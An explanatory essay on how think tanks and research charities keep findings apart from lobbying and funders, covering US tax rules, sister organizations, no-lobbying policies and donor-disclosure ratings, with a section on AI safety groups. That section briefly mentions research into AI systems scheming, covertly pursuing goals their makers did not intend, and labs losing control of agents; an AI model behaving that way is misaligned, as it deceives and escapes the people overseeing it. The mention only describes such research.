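# How research organizations separate their findings from lobbying, and whether AI safety groups do

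## What has to be kept apart, and why

Think tanks, charities, universities and scientific academies publish research on questions that legislatures later decide. Many also want a particular law, or take money from people who do. A firewall is any rule or structure that stops an organization's lobbying aims or its funders from shaping its findings. The common ones are a separate organization for lobbying, a ban on lobbying, disclosure of funders, screening of researchers for conflicts of interest, and outside review of drafts. AI safety groups study how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Their field is young, and they face the same problem because many of them measure a risk and also hold views on what governments should do about it.

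Suppose an institute counts the fires started by home batteries, the wall-mounted units that store power from solar panels. The institute also campaigns for a state bill to ban the batteries indoors, and half its budget comes from one donor who badly wants the bill to pass. Even if everyone involved is honest and the count is right, a legislator reading it can't easily tell whether it would have been the same if the institute and its donor had wanted something else.

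In 2016, the New York Times reported that the Brookings Institution, a prominent Washington think tank, took hundreds of thousands of dollars from a real estate developer, made one of the developer's executives a senior fellow, and praised the developer's $8 billion investment in San Francisco. The Journalist's Resource cites this report in its guide for reporters who quote think tanks.

### Research, advocacy and lobbying

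Counting fires is research, as long as the method could have produced a low number as easily as a high one. If the institute's director writes a newspaper column calling indoor batteries too dangerous, that is advocacy, which means arguing publicly for a policy or cause. Lobbying is narrower and means trying to influence specific legislation by contacting officials or urging the public to contact them. In the terms used by the US tax authority, the IRS, visiting a state senator to discuss the bill is direct lobbying, and publishing a web page that asks readers to phone the senator about it is grass roots lobbying.

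A group that promises not to lobby has promised less than most listeners probably suppose. The IRS defines legislation to include bills, resolutions, ballot measures and votes to confirm appointees, but not the actions of executive agencies or courts. So the institute could press the state fire marshal for a stricter installation rule without lobbying in this sense. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a guide written for Congress, lists other activities that usually don't count as lobbying, including publishing nonpartisan research, discussing broad social issues without discussing a specific bill, and testifying when a legislature officially asks. But an article that appeals to the public on a general policy position can count as lobbying even if it names no bill.

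US law offers two main legal forms for this kind of work, both named after paragraphs of the tax code. The differences below come from Chung's comparison and IRS guidance on social welfare organizations.

| | 501(c)(3), a charity | 501(c)(4), a social welfare organization |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Some, but not as a substantial part of its activities | Unlimited, if it relates to the organization's purpose |
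| Election campaigns | None | Some, if this is not the primary activity |
| Can donors deduct gifts from their taxes? | Yes | No |
| Names of large donors | Go to the IRS, which makes them public only for private foundations (charities with few sources of money) | Stay in the organization's own records |

Many causes therefore use a charity for research and education and a legally separate sister organization, a 501(c)(4), for lobbying. Congress limited lobbying by charities in 1934, and the sparse record suggests that members disliked the idea of tax-deductible gifts paying for it. Chung's account of the debate doesn't mention the integrity of research. The tax rules were made for a different purpose than protecting research, and relying on them leaves a large gap. They don't require an ordinary research charity to tell the public who funds it, so disclosure is mostly voluntary.

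### Four points of entry

Lisa Bero, who studies how sponsors affect research, describes a "cycle of bias" in which bias can enter through the question, the method, the conduct of the study, and whether the results are reported in full. Her account appears in *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the record of a workshop at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. For an institute that counts things, method and conduct are close enough to treat together. The wording of conclusions needs separate treatment, because a campaign mostly uses the wording. Nearly all the evidence comes from drugs, tobacco and food, where outsiders have been able to compare sponsored studies with others or read company files released through lawsuits.

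A research organization's choice of question can mislead even if every number in its report is accurate. The battery institute asks how often indoor batteries catch fire, but not how often the gas boilers in the same basements do, which a legislator weighing a ban would want to know. Bero gives examples of this. Coca-Cola was much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar. Five tobacco companies paid for peer-reviewed research on indoor air that covered topics such as carpet fumes and the benefits of office plants, but none of it dealt with secondhand smoke.

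Outside review of drafts does little to protect the choice of research question, since reviewers arrive after someone has picked it. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, point out that preregistration, the practice of publishing hypotheses and an analysis plan before seeing the data, has the same weakness. The most direct safeguard is to change the funding so that no donor can steer the agenda. Funding disclosure is weaker, but a reader who knows about the donor can at least ask about the boilers.

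The method also needs protection, because the result depends on choices such as what counts as a fire. If the institute includes every unit that smoked and shut itself off, the total might double. The usual safeguards are screening, which keeps people with a stake in the answer away from such decisions, and review by independent experts who can object to the definition. It is less clear how much these checks catch. Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies did no worse on the standard tests of method and did better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment), but they reported results favorable to the product 1.27 times as often.

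Bero attributes the clean methods in drug trials to regulators, who often set them. No regulator tells a policy institute how to count battery fires, so bias can probably enter through the method more easily there than in drug trials. Where standards do exist, interested parties may try to write them. Bero describes the tobacco industry promoting rules of evidence that would have required larger effects before anyone could call secondhand smoke harmful.

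Suppose the finished count shows three fires a year per 100,000 indoor units against two per 100,000 outdoors, with a wide margin of error. The summary could report that indoor installation raises the risk by half, or that fires are rare in both places and the difference may be chance. A campaigner will want the first version, and a legislator may read only the summary. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies reached conclusions favoring the product 1.34 times as often as other studies did, and that their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. They rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality, and the finding on agreement rests on only six papers.

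Publication review is the practice aimed at wording, and it can either protect the wording or distort it. Independent experts who read the draft will ask why the summary omits the margin of error. But if the donor or the campaign director reviews the draft with power to change the text, they can slant it to suit their interests. Moving the campaign into another organization is supposed to help here too, by removing the campaign director from the review.

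The last opening is the decision to publish or hold back. Suppose the next year's count shows no difference between indoors and outdoors, and the committee votes in three weeks. The institute can release the figures or decide that the data need another look. Bero's example is gabapentin, which its maker tested against nerve pain. Seven of 19 company-sponsored trials were never published, and internal documents showed that results were published when they were statistically significant and tended not to be otherwise.

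To protect their findings, researchers need a written guarantee of editorial control, the final say over what a publication states and whether it appears. Ruth Levine, then a program director at the Hewlett Foundation, a large US grant-maker, warned think tanks in a 2015 talk published by Research to Action that some funders require a look at findings beforehand and reserve the right to limit publication. She advised settling the policy long before a case comes up, because once one does, some researcher will badly want the grant.

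### Pressure from funders and pressure from the campaign

The donor and the campaign are separate threats to the research, and fixing one can leave the other in place. If many small gifts replaced the donor's money, the campaign would still go on. The staff have spent two years telling legislators that indoor batteries are dangerous, so a low count would embarrass the analysts' colleagues. If the organization kept the donor and dropped the campaign, the analysts would no longer have a bill to win, but they would still know whose money pays their salaries. Moving the lobbying to a sister organization takes it out of the research body but may not remove the donor's influence, because the donor can fund both. Disclosure identifies the donor but adds nothing about the campaign, which was already public.

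The term "conflict of interest" fits the donor better than the campaign. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) starts from the Institute of Medicine's definition, which is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgment about a primary one. For a researcher, the primary interest is that of the people who rely on the findings. An older National Academies policy, reproduced in *NAS on COI* (Pielke, 2010), describes the secondary interest as ordinarily financial and as something more than individual bias. A conflict of interest is a fact about someone's position, and the National Academies' disclosure form for prospective committee members states that finding one is not an assessment of their behavior or character. The battery institute's lead analyst has a conflict of interest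 even if the donor has never asked for anything.

Bero and Grundy would not count the analyst's belief in the bill as a conflict of interest. They put beliefs, training and advocacy positions in a separate class of "interests", and offer three rules of thumb for recognizing a conflict. A person can in principle get rid of it, for instance by selling shares, it biases results in a predictable direction, and its effects can spread well beyond one individual, as those of a sponsor's money do. They have a practical reason for not mixing the two. They cite an analysis of advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that every removal of an expert for an "intellectual" conflict led to a decision that favored industry, and that no committee had removed anyone for supporting a product.

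That is a good reason not to exclude researchers for having opinions, but a weaker reason to accept an organization that is actively campaigning. Bero and Grundy class an organization's policy positions as mere interests, yet the battery institute's campaign seems to meet all three of their tests. The institute could drop the campaign, which pushes every count in the same direction and affects all of its employees.

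Campaign pressure can produce white hat bias, which Catalog of Bias' *White hat bias* defines as bending scientific work, deliberately or not, toward conclusions that seem socially or morally good. One of its examples is a study reporting that vaping raised the risk of heart attacks, although many of the heart attacks in the data had happened years before the person started vaping. The journal later retracted the study. Another example is a set of 437 articles that cited a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir for COVID-19. Of these, 55.8% reported only benefits and 6.4% only harms, though according to the entry, optimism and editors' priorities during a pandemic may explain part of that pattern. The evidence on campaign pressure consists mostly of cases like these and is much thinner than the evidence on funders.

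The two pressures often occur together. LSE's *How funder pressures can torpedo the credibility of research* (2017), written about Google's relationship with the think tank New America, blames funders' growing demand for "visibility" and "impact", which at worst pushes grantees to promote the funder's agenda. Levine's example was Norway, which appeared to be buying access to Washington policymakers by funding the Center for Global Development, according to a 2014 New York Times report. Nobody found wrongdoing, but the suspicion alone did damage.

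The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Debate Over Foreign Funding of U.S. Think Tanks* replies to that newspaper story. It argues that think tanks have thousands of donors with competing interests, and that a place like Brookings has no policy on the Middle East, only scholars who disagree about it. This is a fairly strong defense of a large institute with no house position, but it doesn't cover an institute that has one big donor and promotes one bill.

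### The AI safety groups

AI safety groups come in roughly three kinds. One is evaluators and measurement groups, which test AI models or collect data about them. METR studies whether the companies building the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their makers did not intend. It also advises governments and develops policy recommendations, according to its *About Apollo*. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that builds tools for overseeing AI systems. Epoch AI gathers data on the field, and the grants in its *Funders* include money for tracking data centers and for a mathematics benchmark.

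Policy institutes work out what governments and companies should do, and often argue for it. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched one such institute, AVERI, in January 2026 to promote outside audits of leading AI models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Campaign groups seek particular laws or limits on AI, and any research they publish serves that goal.

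In this field, funder pressure can come from the company being tested. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which AI developers describe a new model and its testing. The developers did 68% of these evaluations in-house. There were few outside evaluators, and their funding came from a small set of recurring sources. Some evaluators took money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

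### Four kinds of advice

People who run, fund and study research organizations disagree about which safeguard matters most, so the battery institute could expect different kinds of advice. Some would tell it to hand the bill to a sister organization or stop working on bills altogether. Others would let it keep lobbying but have it publish the donor's name, the amount and the purpose. On Think Tanks' *The price of independence* takes this view, granting that complete independence may be a daunting task and calling openness about funding essential. Still others would have the institute keep anyone with a stake in the bill from working on the fire count, and send the draft to outside experts before release.

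The remaining advisers doubt that any of this can work while one donor covers half the budget, and would change who pays. Levine at least partly agrees. She recommended strong leadership, money from many sources, and core funding, which supports an organization as a whole rather than a single project.

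## The case for moving lobbying out of the research body

Advisers who want to move lobbying out of the research body disagree about where it should go. Some would hand it to a sister organization, so that the cause keeps its lobbyists. Others would end it, and perhaps stop making policy recommendations of any kind. Most features of the first arrangement exist to satisfy tax rules.

### How much a charity may lobby

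Suppose the institute is a 501(c)(3) charity that spends $4 million a year. It may lobby, as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of its activities. There is no official threshold for "substantial"; the IRS weighs all the facts of a case, including the charity's spending on lobbying and the hours that staff and volunteers give to it. *Public Charities can Lobby* (2021), a guide for nonprofits, reports that most tax advisers regard 3–5% of a charity's activities as safe. The definition of lobbying is vague under this test too. A charity can lose its tax exemption for a single year of excessive lobbying.

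Congress had its own concerns about the test, and in 1976 it gave charities an alternative, as Tax Notes recounts. Under section 501(h) of the tax code, a charity other than a church or private foundation can file a form and have the IRS look only at what it spends. The allowance becomes a smaller share of the budget as the charity grows. These are the amounts in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*:

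| Yearly spending on charitable purposes | Lobbying allowance |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of the spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of the amount over $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of the amount over $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of the amount over $1.5 million |
| Over $17 million | $1 million |

If all of the institute's $4 million counts as spending on charitable purposes, the sum is:

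$225,000 + 5% × ($4,000,000 − $1,500,000) = $225,000 + $125,000 = $350,000

The institute may spend up to a quarter of this $350,000, or $87,500, on grass roots lobbying, which asks the public to contact legislators. If it spent $400,000 on visits to senators, it would owe a 25% tax on the extra $50,000, or $12,500. It would risk its tax exemption only if it lobbied excessively over a four-year period. Volunteers' visits to senators don't count toward the limit, though their hours would count under the older test. The spending limits also come with a clearer definition of lobbying, according to Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (2021).

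So an ordinary research charity can do a fair amount of lobbying without a second organization. The institute's allowance is almost 9% of its budget. For large think tanks the share is much smaller, because the allowance is capped at $1 million. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, budgeted $75 million for expenses in 2010, according to the Capital Research Center's *Heritage Foundation Spins Off New Advocacy Group*. Under section 501(h) it could have spent at most about 1.3% of that on lobbying.

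### Reports that recommend a bill

Most research doesn't count toward the allowance, because Treasury regulations exclude "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research" from lobbying. The institute could publish a report on battery fires, conclude in it that the legislature should pass the ban, and send a copy to every senator, and none of this would legally count as lobbying. The report must present the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. The institute can't send it only to people on one side of the question or use it to directly urge readers to contact their legislators.

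This is about the closest the lobbying rules come to a test of research quality, and the standard is low. A report could meet it even if the donor had picked the question and the campaign director had decided what counts as a fire.

### The right to a lobbying affiliate

A charity that wants to lobby beyond its limits can do so through a 501(c)(4). The main authority for this is *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), a U.S. Supreme Court case that the nonprofit lost. Taxation With Representation promoted its view of the public interest in tax policy. Its founders meant it to replace two organizations: a charity that published a journal and went to court, and a 501(c)(4) that lobbied. They wanted one charity to do all of this with tax-deductible gifts. When the IRS refused, the group sued, arguing that the lobbying limit violated its freedom of speech and that Congress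 was treating it unfairly by letting veterans' organizations lobby with deductible gifts.

The justices ruled unanimously against the group. They reasoned that tax deductions for gifts are a form of public subsidy, and that Congress had merely declined to subsidize lobbying. The group could go back to operating as two organizations. In a footnote, the Court observed that the IRS apparently required only that the two be separately incorporated and keep records showing that no deductible gifts paid for lobbying.

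Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for himself and two others, agreed only because the charity could lobby through an affiliate. Without that option, he argued, a charity would lose its tax benefits for exercising a constitutional right. He thought the affiliate solved this problem only if the charity could control what it said, because letting someone else speak doesn't make up for restricting the charity's own speech. If the IRS tried to limit that control, he wrote, the First Amendment problems would be "insurmountable".

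Blackmun's reasoning is an awkward basis for a research firewall, because he wanted the charity to be able to direct its affiliate's lobbying, whereas a firewall is supposed to separate the two. Mayer (2024), in *Nonprofit Corporations & Politics*, notes that later Supreme Court decisions endorsed Blackmun's approach, although Justices Scalia and Thomas rejected it.

Mayer thinks that whether a charity and its lobbying affiliate should be allowed close ties depends on why Congress limited lobbying by charities, which is unclear from the record. If the only aim was to keep tax-deductible donations out of politics, separating the money is enough, and a shared board does no harm. If members of Congress thought political activity was inherently wrong for a charity, a charity shouldn't be able to avoid the limit by setting up an affiliate, and there is a case for counting the affiliate's lobbying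 as the charity's. Current law follows the first view, so any protection for research findings is a side effect.

### How a pair runs day to day

According to *The Connection*, a handbook for nonprofits (Schadler and Ratliff 2024), a charity and its lobbying affiliate each need their own board, bank account, books and tax return, but the same people can serve on both boards. In one example, the lobbying group's board meets and adjourns, and then the directors who also serve the charity start a second meeting with its own minutes. Staff can also work for both organizations. They record their hours on timesheets, and the lobbying group repays the charity for its share of their salaries, generally within 30 to 60 days. A written agreement covers shared staff, rent and equipment. A second contract may license the name, in case the affiliate's board later changes its mission.

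The law requires some of these measures, and the rest are prudent. The IRS treats the charity and its affiliate as separate unless the affiliate is merely the charity's arm or agent, so a charity has good reason to keep separate minutes even where no statute mentions them. The table draws on Mayer and on Schadler and Ratliff.

| | What the law, as lawyers usually read it, requires | What the pair can choose |
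|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Two separate organizations | Who founds and leads them |
| Boards | Separate meetings and decisions | Whether the same people sit on both |
| Money | Separate accounts, and no charity subsidy for the affiliate's lobbying beyond the charity's own limits | Whether the charity makes grants for the affiliate's other work |
| Staff | Each side pays for the time it uses | Whether they share staff, and how they record the hours |
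| Offices and name | The affiliate pays its share of the costs | Whether to share an office or a brand |
| Findings | Nothing | Who picks questions, reads drafts and decides on release |

Some good legal advice would weaken a firewall between research and lobbying. Schadler and Ratliff tell the lobbying group to overpay when a shared cost is in doubt, because money flowing from it to the charity carries no significant legal risk. For the fire count, money flowing that way is the worry, because the campaign would be paying for the analysts. They also see little risk in identical boards if the affiliate only lobbies, but recommend that most of the charity's board members be different people if the affiliate takes part in election campaigns. The institute would want most of its board to be different as soon as there was a bill.

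Election law offers a better model because it deals with influence as well as money. Mayer explains that when a group coordinates its spending with a candidate, the law usually treats the spending as a donation to that candidate, even if the two have no formal tie. Schadler and Ratliff explain how a consultant who has worked for a candidate and also works for an outside group can avoid this, by setting up a written policy that keeps the candidate's plans from the people making the group's advertisements. Everyone affected must receive the policy, and it is no defense if the information gets through anyway. The battery institute could write a similar policy to stop its lobbyists from seeing draft counts or helping to choose questions. Tax law wouldn't require the policy, and the institute would already have the added costs and paperwork of a second organization.

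### Two Washington pairs

The Center for American Progress (CAP), a progressive think tank, has a legally separate sister organization, the Center for American Progress Action Fund, but the two are closely entangled in practice. The Action Fund reported in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023) that it hires nobody directly. CAP employs the staff of both organizations and pays the overhead, and the Action Fund reimburses its share under an agreement that both boards approved. The Action Fund's president worked an average of 33 hours a week for it, while its chief executive, Patrick Gaspard, who was also running CAP at the time, worked three.

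In the same filing, the Center for American Progress Action Fund called CAP an "unrelated" organization, but its website calls CAP "our sister organization". Both descriptions can be correct, because the tax form doesn't count two groups as related if they operate independently and no third body controls them. But telling a legislator that the two organizations are unrelated would be misleading.

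CAP also funds the Action Fund. Grantable's *Center for American Progress Action Fund*, which compiles tax filings, lists $22.3 million in grants from CAP between 2020 and 2023. That is more than half of the $39.3 million it lists from all funders between 2020 and 2024. The lobbying side therefore depended heavily on the research side, though the size of the grants doesn't show that CAP's money paid for lobbying, since a charity can lawfully fund an affiliate's charitable work. The Action Fund does some research itself. In 2023 it spent about $511,000 on policy programs, which it described as research and analysis, and $8.3 million on outreach and advocacy.

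John Podesta, a former White House chief of staff, helped found both CAP and the Action Fund. InfluenceWatch, a site critical of CAP, quotes a Boston Globe report that CAP's founders set out from the start to push an agenda on Congress and the White House. If that is right, the agenda predates the Action Fund, and moving the lobbying there could not have removed it from CAP's research.

The Heritage Foundation initially kept its lobbying arm more separate. When it launched Heritage Action for America in 2010, the Capital Research Center reported plans for 8 to 12 staff in separate offices and an initial $1 million. Heritage Action's first head, Michael Needham, had been chief of staff to the Foundation's president, Edwin Feulner. In *New Fangs for the Conservative Beast*, Feulner and Needham (2010) borrowed a line from Ronald Reagan to explain the division of labor. The Foundation would shed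 light with its research, and Heritage Action would supply the heat through television advertisements and visits from constituents.

A decent case for the sister organization is that the research comes first and other people then promote it. In its announcement, carried by The Daily Signal, the Heritage Foundation contrasted this with groups that set up a think tank as a "façade" to lend credibility to their political goals. The announcement described the job of Heritage Action, the sister organization, as pressing members of Congress to adopt the Foundation's recommendations, so the two were never meant to hold different views.

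The Heritage Foundation and Heritage Action grew closer over time. The Foundation's *Annual Report* (2023) reports that the two "started working closer than ever", and describes campaign teams pursuing seven policy priorities across the whole "Heritage enterprise". Money seems to be a weaker link at Heritage than at CAP. Grantable's *Heritage Action for America* records that $1.6 million of the $10.7 million in grants between 2019 and 2025 came from the Foundation. The two are linked mostly by a shared list of priorities, which no accounting rule can detect.

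Heritage Action also shares the Heritage Foundation's brand, so a problem at either organization is likely to become a problem for both. Bloomberg Government's *Heritage Action Bumps Up Lobby Budget as New Leader Takes Over* (2026) reports that Heritage Action's federal lobbying fell steeply in 2025, during staff turnover and "high-profile turmoil" at the Foundation. It recovered from $20,000 in the last quarter of 2025 to $250,000 in the first quarter of 2026. The timing doesn't prove that these events caused the drop.

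A sister organization would help the battery institute somewhat if the campaign director moved there. The analysts would no longer report to someone whose job is to pass the bill, and their own job descriptions wouldn't mention the bill. Much of that benefit disappears if one chief executive runs both organizations. Mayer cites the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its charitable foundation as an example of that arrangement. The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund are a broadly similar pair.

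### Doing no lobbying at all

Epoch AI, which gathers data on the AI field, states that it does not lobby, advocate any stance on AI policy or make policy recommendations. This goes well beyond what tax law requires of a charity. It also rules out pressing an agency for a stricter rule, which a group that promises only not to lobby can still do. Epoch describes its staff's opinions as diverse. It argues that a source of data with no agenda is a service in itself, and that governments can use it to make wiser policies.

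The rule still allows researchers to point out a policy's consequences. Epoch's example is a law that applies only to developers who train AI models using computing power above a set threshold. Epoch might estimate how many developers the law would cover, and add that keeping the number small will require raising the threshold over time. Similarly, the battery institute could tell senators that a ban would cover 40,000 homes, and that exempting garages would halve that number, without saying whether they should vote for the ban.

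Statements like these have the form "if you want this, you will need that", and the legislator is supposed to supply the goal. But the researcher chooses which goals to analyze. If Epoch explained only how to keep such a law narrow, and never what it would take to cover every model that might be dangerous, its work would be much more useful to one side of the debate, even if each statement were accurate.

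The rule also doesn't cover the choice of topics. Epoch openly says that it has an "opinionated view" of which questions matter and that it prefers partners who make important decisions about AI. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio, and a ban on lobbying doesn't address whether it should.

Epoch's rule also has a drawback. If the institute's analysts discovered that one model of battery was extremely dangerous, most people would want them to say that it should come off the market. Under the rule, they could publish the number of fires the model was likely to cause but would have to leave that conclusion to others. The rule suits an organization that mainly measures things, but it would be a strange choice for an institute whose purpose is to work out what governments should do.

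Brookings and RAND take a looser approach, staying out of policy debates as institutions but letting their researchers take part. Brookings attaches a notice to its publications that the conclusions are the authors' own, not the institution's. RAND, which does much of its research for US government agencies, puts a similar notice on its researchers' testimony to Congress. Scholars at both places recommend policies under their own names. Both are charities, so the ordinary tax limits on lobbying apply if their staff lobby as part of the job.

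The main advantage is that the analysts have no official line to defend. A Brookings scholar who finds that a popular policy doesn't work may annoy a colleague, but hasn't contradicted Brookings. The battery institute couldn't get this benefit by printing a notice on its reports while its director kept campaigning. And even when a notice says who is responsible for a report, a senator will probably give the report more weight if it has the Brookings name on the cover.

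### Can neutrality hide advocacy?

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, argues that an expert who claims to stay out of politics can do more damage than one who campaigns openly. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he describes an "issue advocate" as someone who tries to narrow a decision-maker's choices, which he considers a normal part of democracy. He objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which experts claim to report only the science while using it to promote a particular policy. Opponents of the policy then have to attack the science, so the two sides argue about data even though their underlying disagreement is about what they want, which data can't settle.

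Pielke thinks experts can sometimes just answer factual questions. If a tornado is heading for a building, everyone inside wants to survive, so good information about its path more or less settles what to do. He contrasts this with abortion, where people disagree about values and more research wouldn't bring them to agree. In disputes like that, he thinks an expert's honest choices are to argue openly for a policy or to act as an "honest broker" who sets out a wide range of options, so that people with different values can each see what acting on theirs would involve.

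AI policy seems much closer to Pielke's abortion example than to his tornado example, because people disagree about both the facts and how much risk is worth taking. By his standard, a measurement group can't be sure that sticking to numbers will keep it neutral. The Heritage Foundation does fairly well on candor, since its 2010 announcement made clear what it wanted. Heritage's complaint about think tanks that serve as a façade is close to Pielke's.

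One reply is that the charge of hidden advocacy could be made against any research group. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that researchers can't keep values out even when deciding how much evidence is enough, because some mistakes do more harm than others. When the battery institute decides whether a unit that smoked and shut itself off counts as a fire, it has to weigh a false alarm against a missed danger. If every count involves such choices, finding one in a neutral group's work doesn't show that the group is secretly campaigning. Douglas wants researchers to make these judgments explicit, which Pielke would presumably welcome.

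A second reply is that a no-lobbying rule is a promise about conduct, which outsiders can partly check by looking for the group's name in lobbying disclosures and for recommendations in its reports. They have no comparable way to check whether its analysts privately hope a bill will pass. Bero and Grundy's distinction between an interest and a conflict of interest also allows an analyst to have such hopes without being disqualified.

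These replies are a good defense of Epoch's promise not to lobby, but a weaker defense of its claim to be "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good for the world. Epoch could support that claim by working through the goals of more than one side. For the law on computing power, it could publish both the threshold that would keep the number of regulated developers small and the one that would cover nearly every model a cautious legislator might worry about.

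## The case for disclosing who pays

Epoch AI tries to keep its interests out of its work. People who favor disclosure doubt that most organizations can do this, and would rather they disclose their interests to readers. On Think Tanks, which studies and advises think tanks, calls complete neutrality unrealistic because think tanks are political by nature and their money, affiliations and ideology all shape their work. In its view, researchers with strong motives can still do rigorous research, and readers can judge that research better if they know the motives.

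Transparify rated think tanks on how open they were about their funding. Its first report, *How Transparent are Think Tanks about Who Funds Them?* (2014), says, "The problem is not funding – the problem is hidden funding". Transparify did not object to gifts from companies, governments or foundations, provided the public could see them.

In *Restoring Trust in the Think Tank Sector*, the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues against a militarized US foreign policy, also expects disclosure to make managers more careful about which gifts they accept. If they know they will have to name a donor, they will look harder at the conflicts of interest and the embarrassment the money might bring. Before accepting a gift, the battery institute's director would have to picture a senator reading the donor's name.

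Knowing who funded research can help a reader judge it, but doesn't settle whether it is right. In the Quincy Institute's panel transcript *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), Michael Hartmann borrows a phrase from the law of evidence and calls funding "relevant but not dispositive". Hartmann worked for almost 20 years at the Bradley Foundation, a conservative grant-maker. He says foundations usually ask applicants who else supports them, and the answer either reassures them or leads them to ask more questions. He thinks everyone who uses a think tank's work should have the same information, and that seems hard to dispute.

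### What a full entry contains

Suppose the battery institute's donor gives $2 million a year, half of the institute's $4 million budget. In a full disclosure, the institute would publish the donor's name, the amount, the purpose, the date and the study the gift paid for.

The donor's name lets a senator check whether the donor sells gas boilers. The amount shows how much the institute would lose if the donor stopped giving. The purpose shows whether the money paid for the fire count or for general running costs. The date lets a reader check whether the institute changed its position after the gift. In *Think tanks, evidence and policy*, Bruckner (2017) imagines a think tank that began to advocate clean energy only after a large grant from a maker of solar panels. The link to the study matters most to a senator who has only the fire report and will never look through the institute's website.

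Transparify turned most of this into a scale of zero to five stars. These are the criteria in Transparify's *How Transparent are Think Tanks about Who Funds Them 2015?* (2015):

| Stars | What the think tank publishes |
|---|---|
| 5 | All donors, with the amounts and the sources of money for particular projects |
| 4 | All donors above $5,000, in at least four precise bands |
| 3 | All or most donors, in two or three broad bands |
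| 2 | All or many donors, with little or no financial information |
| 1 | Some donors, but no systematic list |
| 0 | Nothing relevant or up to date |

Think tanks could get four or five stars with up to 15% of their funding from anonymous sources. The raters looked only at what was on a think tank's website, including its annual reports, and ignored anything three or more years old. Two people rated each think tank separately, and an adjudication process settled their disagreements. Transparify then checked the result with every think tank that got three stars or fewer.

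The scale measures only openness, so the battery institute could earn five stars while depending on one donor for half its budget and campaigning for the bill that donor wants.

### Transparify's ratings

Transparify rated the same 169 think tanks, in 47 countries, several times. The number with four or five stars rose from 25 at the start to 35 by the time Transparify published its first report in May 2014, and to 49 by January 2015. The number with five stars rose from 12 to 21 to 31 over the same period.

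Some of these changes were very quick. The Pew Research Center went from one star to five in less than a year. Transparify had written to the think tanks about their ratings, and ten of them reached four or five stars within the first four months of 2014. Inattention had probably held those ten back more than any objection to naming donors. Transparify had expected the number of transparent think tanks to double before the 2015 report, but it rose by only 40%. One think tank, Britain's Overseas Development Institute, fell from five stars to two.

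In 2017 Transparify rated 27 British think tanks and found 17 of them transparent. Bruckner, who worked for Transparify, reports that the think tanks rated one star or none together spent more than £22 million a year. The British ratings had a category below zero stars, "deceptive", for think tanks that appear to disclose a lot but hide major donors who might embarrass them.

Bruckner's main example of secrecy is the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Leaked documents showed in 2016 that it had signed a contract worth at least £25 million with Bahrain, and that both sides had promised to keep most of the money secret. The institute replied that it took no funding that might compromise its independence. Bruckner asks why, in that case, it had tried to hide a donor that may have supplied nearly half its income.

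He goes further and concludes that think tanks that hide their donors usually have something to hide. The evidence for this is weak, because he lists scandals at these think tanks, including three that had taken undisclosed money from tobacco companies, but describes no similar search among those that disclose their donors.

### Who pays US think tanks

Transparify last updated its ratings in 2018. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, published in January 2025, rates 50 prominent US think tanks in an attempt to fill the gap, also on a five-point scale. A think tank gets one point for publishing a list of donors, one if the list has no anonymous donors of $10,000 or more, and one for updating it every year. It gets two more points for giving the exact amount of each donation, or one more for sorting donations into four or more bands by size.

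Nine of the 50 were rated fully transparent and 23 partly transparent. The other 18 named no donors. Quincy gave itself four points out of five. One of the nine, the Berggruen Institute, has a single donor, so an organization can score high and still depend completely on one funder.

Quincy also added up what the think tanks had reported receiving between 2019 and 2023:

| Source of money | Reported total |
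|---|---|
| Foreign governments and companies they own | More than $110 million |
| Large Pentagon contractors | More than $34.7 million |
| US government | At least $1.49 billion, of which $1.4 billion went to RAND |

The true totals are higher because 18 think tanks reported nothing and Quincy counted each gift reported as a range at the bottom of that range. An update, the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026), covers 75 foreign policy think tanks. In 2024, foreign governments gave them more than $25 million and Pentagon contractors gave $7 million. About 40% of the think tanks named no donors.

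It is hard to tell whether US think tanks are becoming more secretive. In 2020, Ben Freeman, who later helped build Quincy's database, found that nearly a quarter of the top US think tanks named no donors. That is lower than the 36% in 2025 and the 40% in 2026, but the lists of think tanks differ. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports a survey in which only 35% of North American respondents disclosed their funding, compared with 67% in Asia and 58% in Africa, though these results depend on who chose to respond.

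Quincy's database covers only the three sources in the table, which Quincy chose partly because they bear on its own concern with militarism. This limit matters more for AI. A reader can use the database to find an arms maker's gift to a think tank that writes about drones, but not an AI developer's gift to a think tank that writes about AI, or a rich individual's gift to either.

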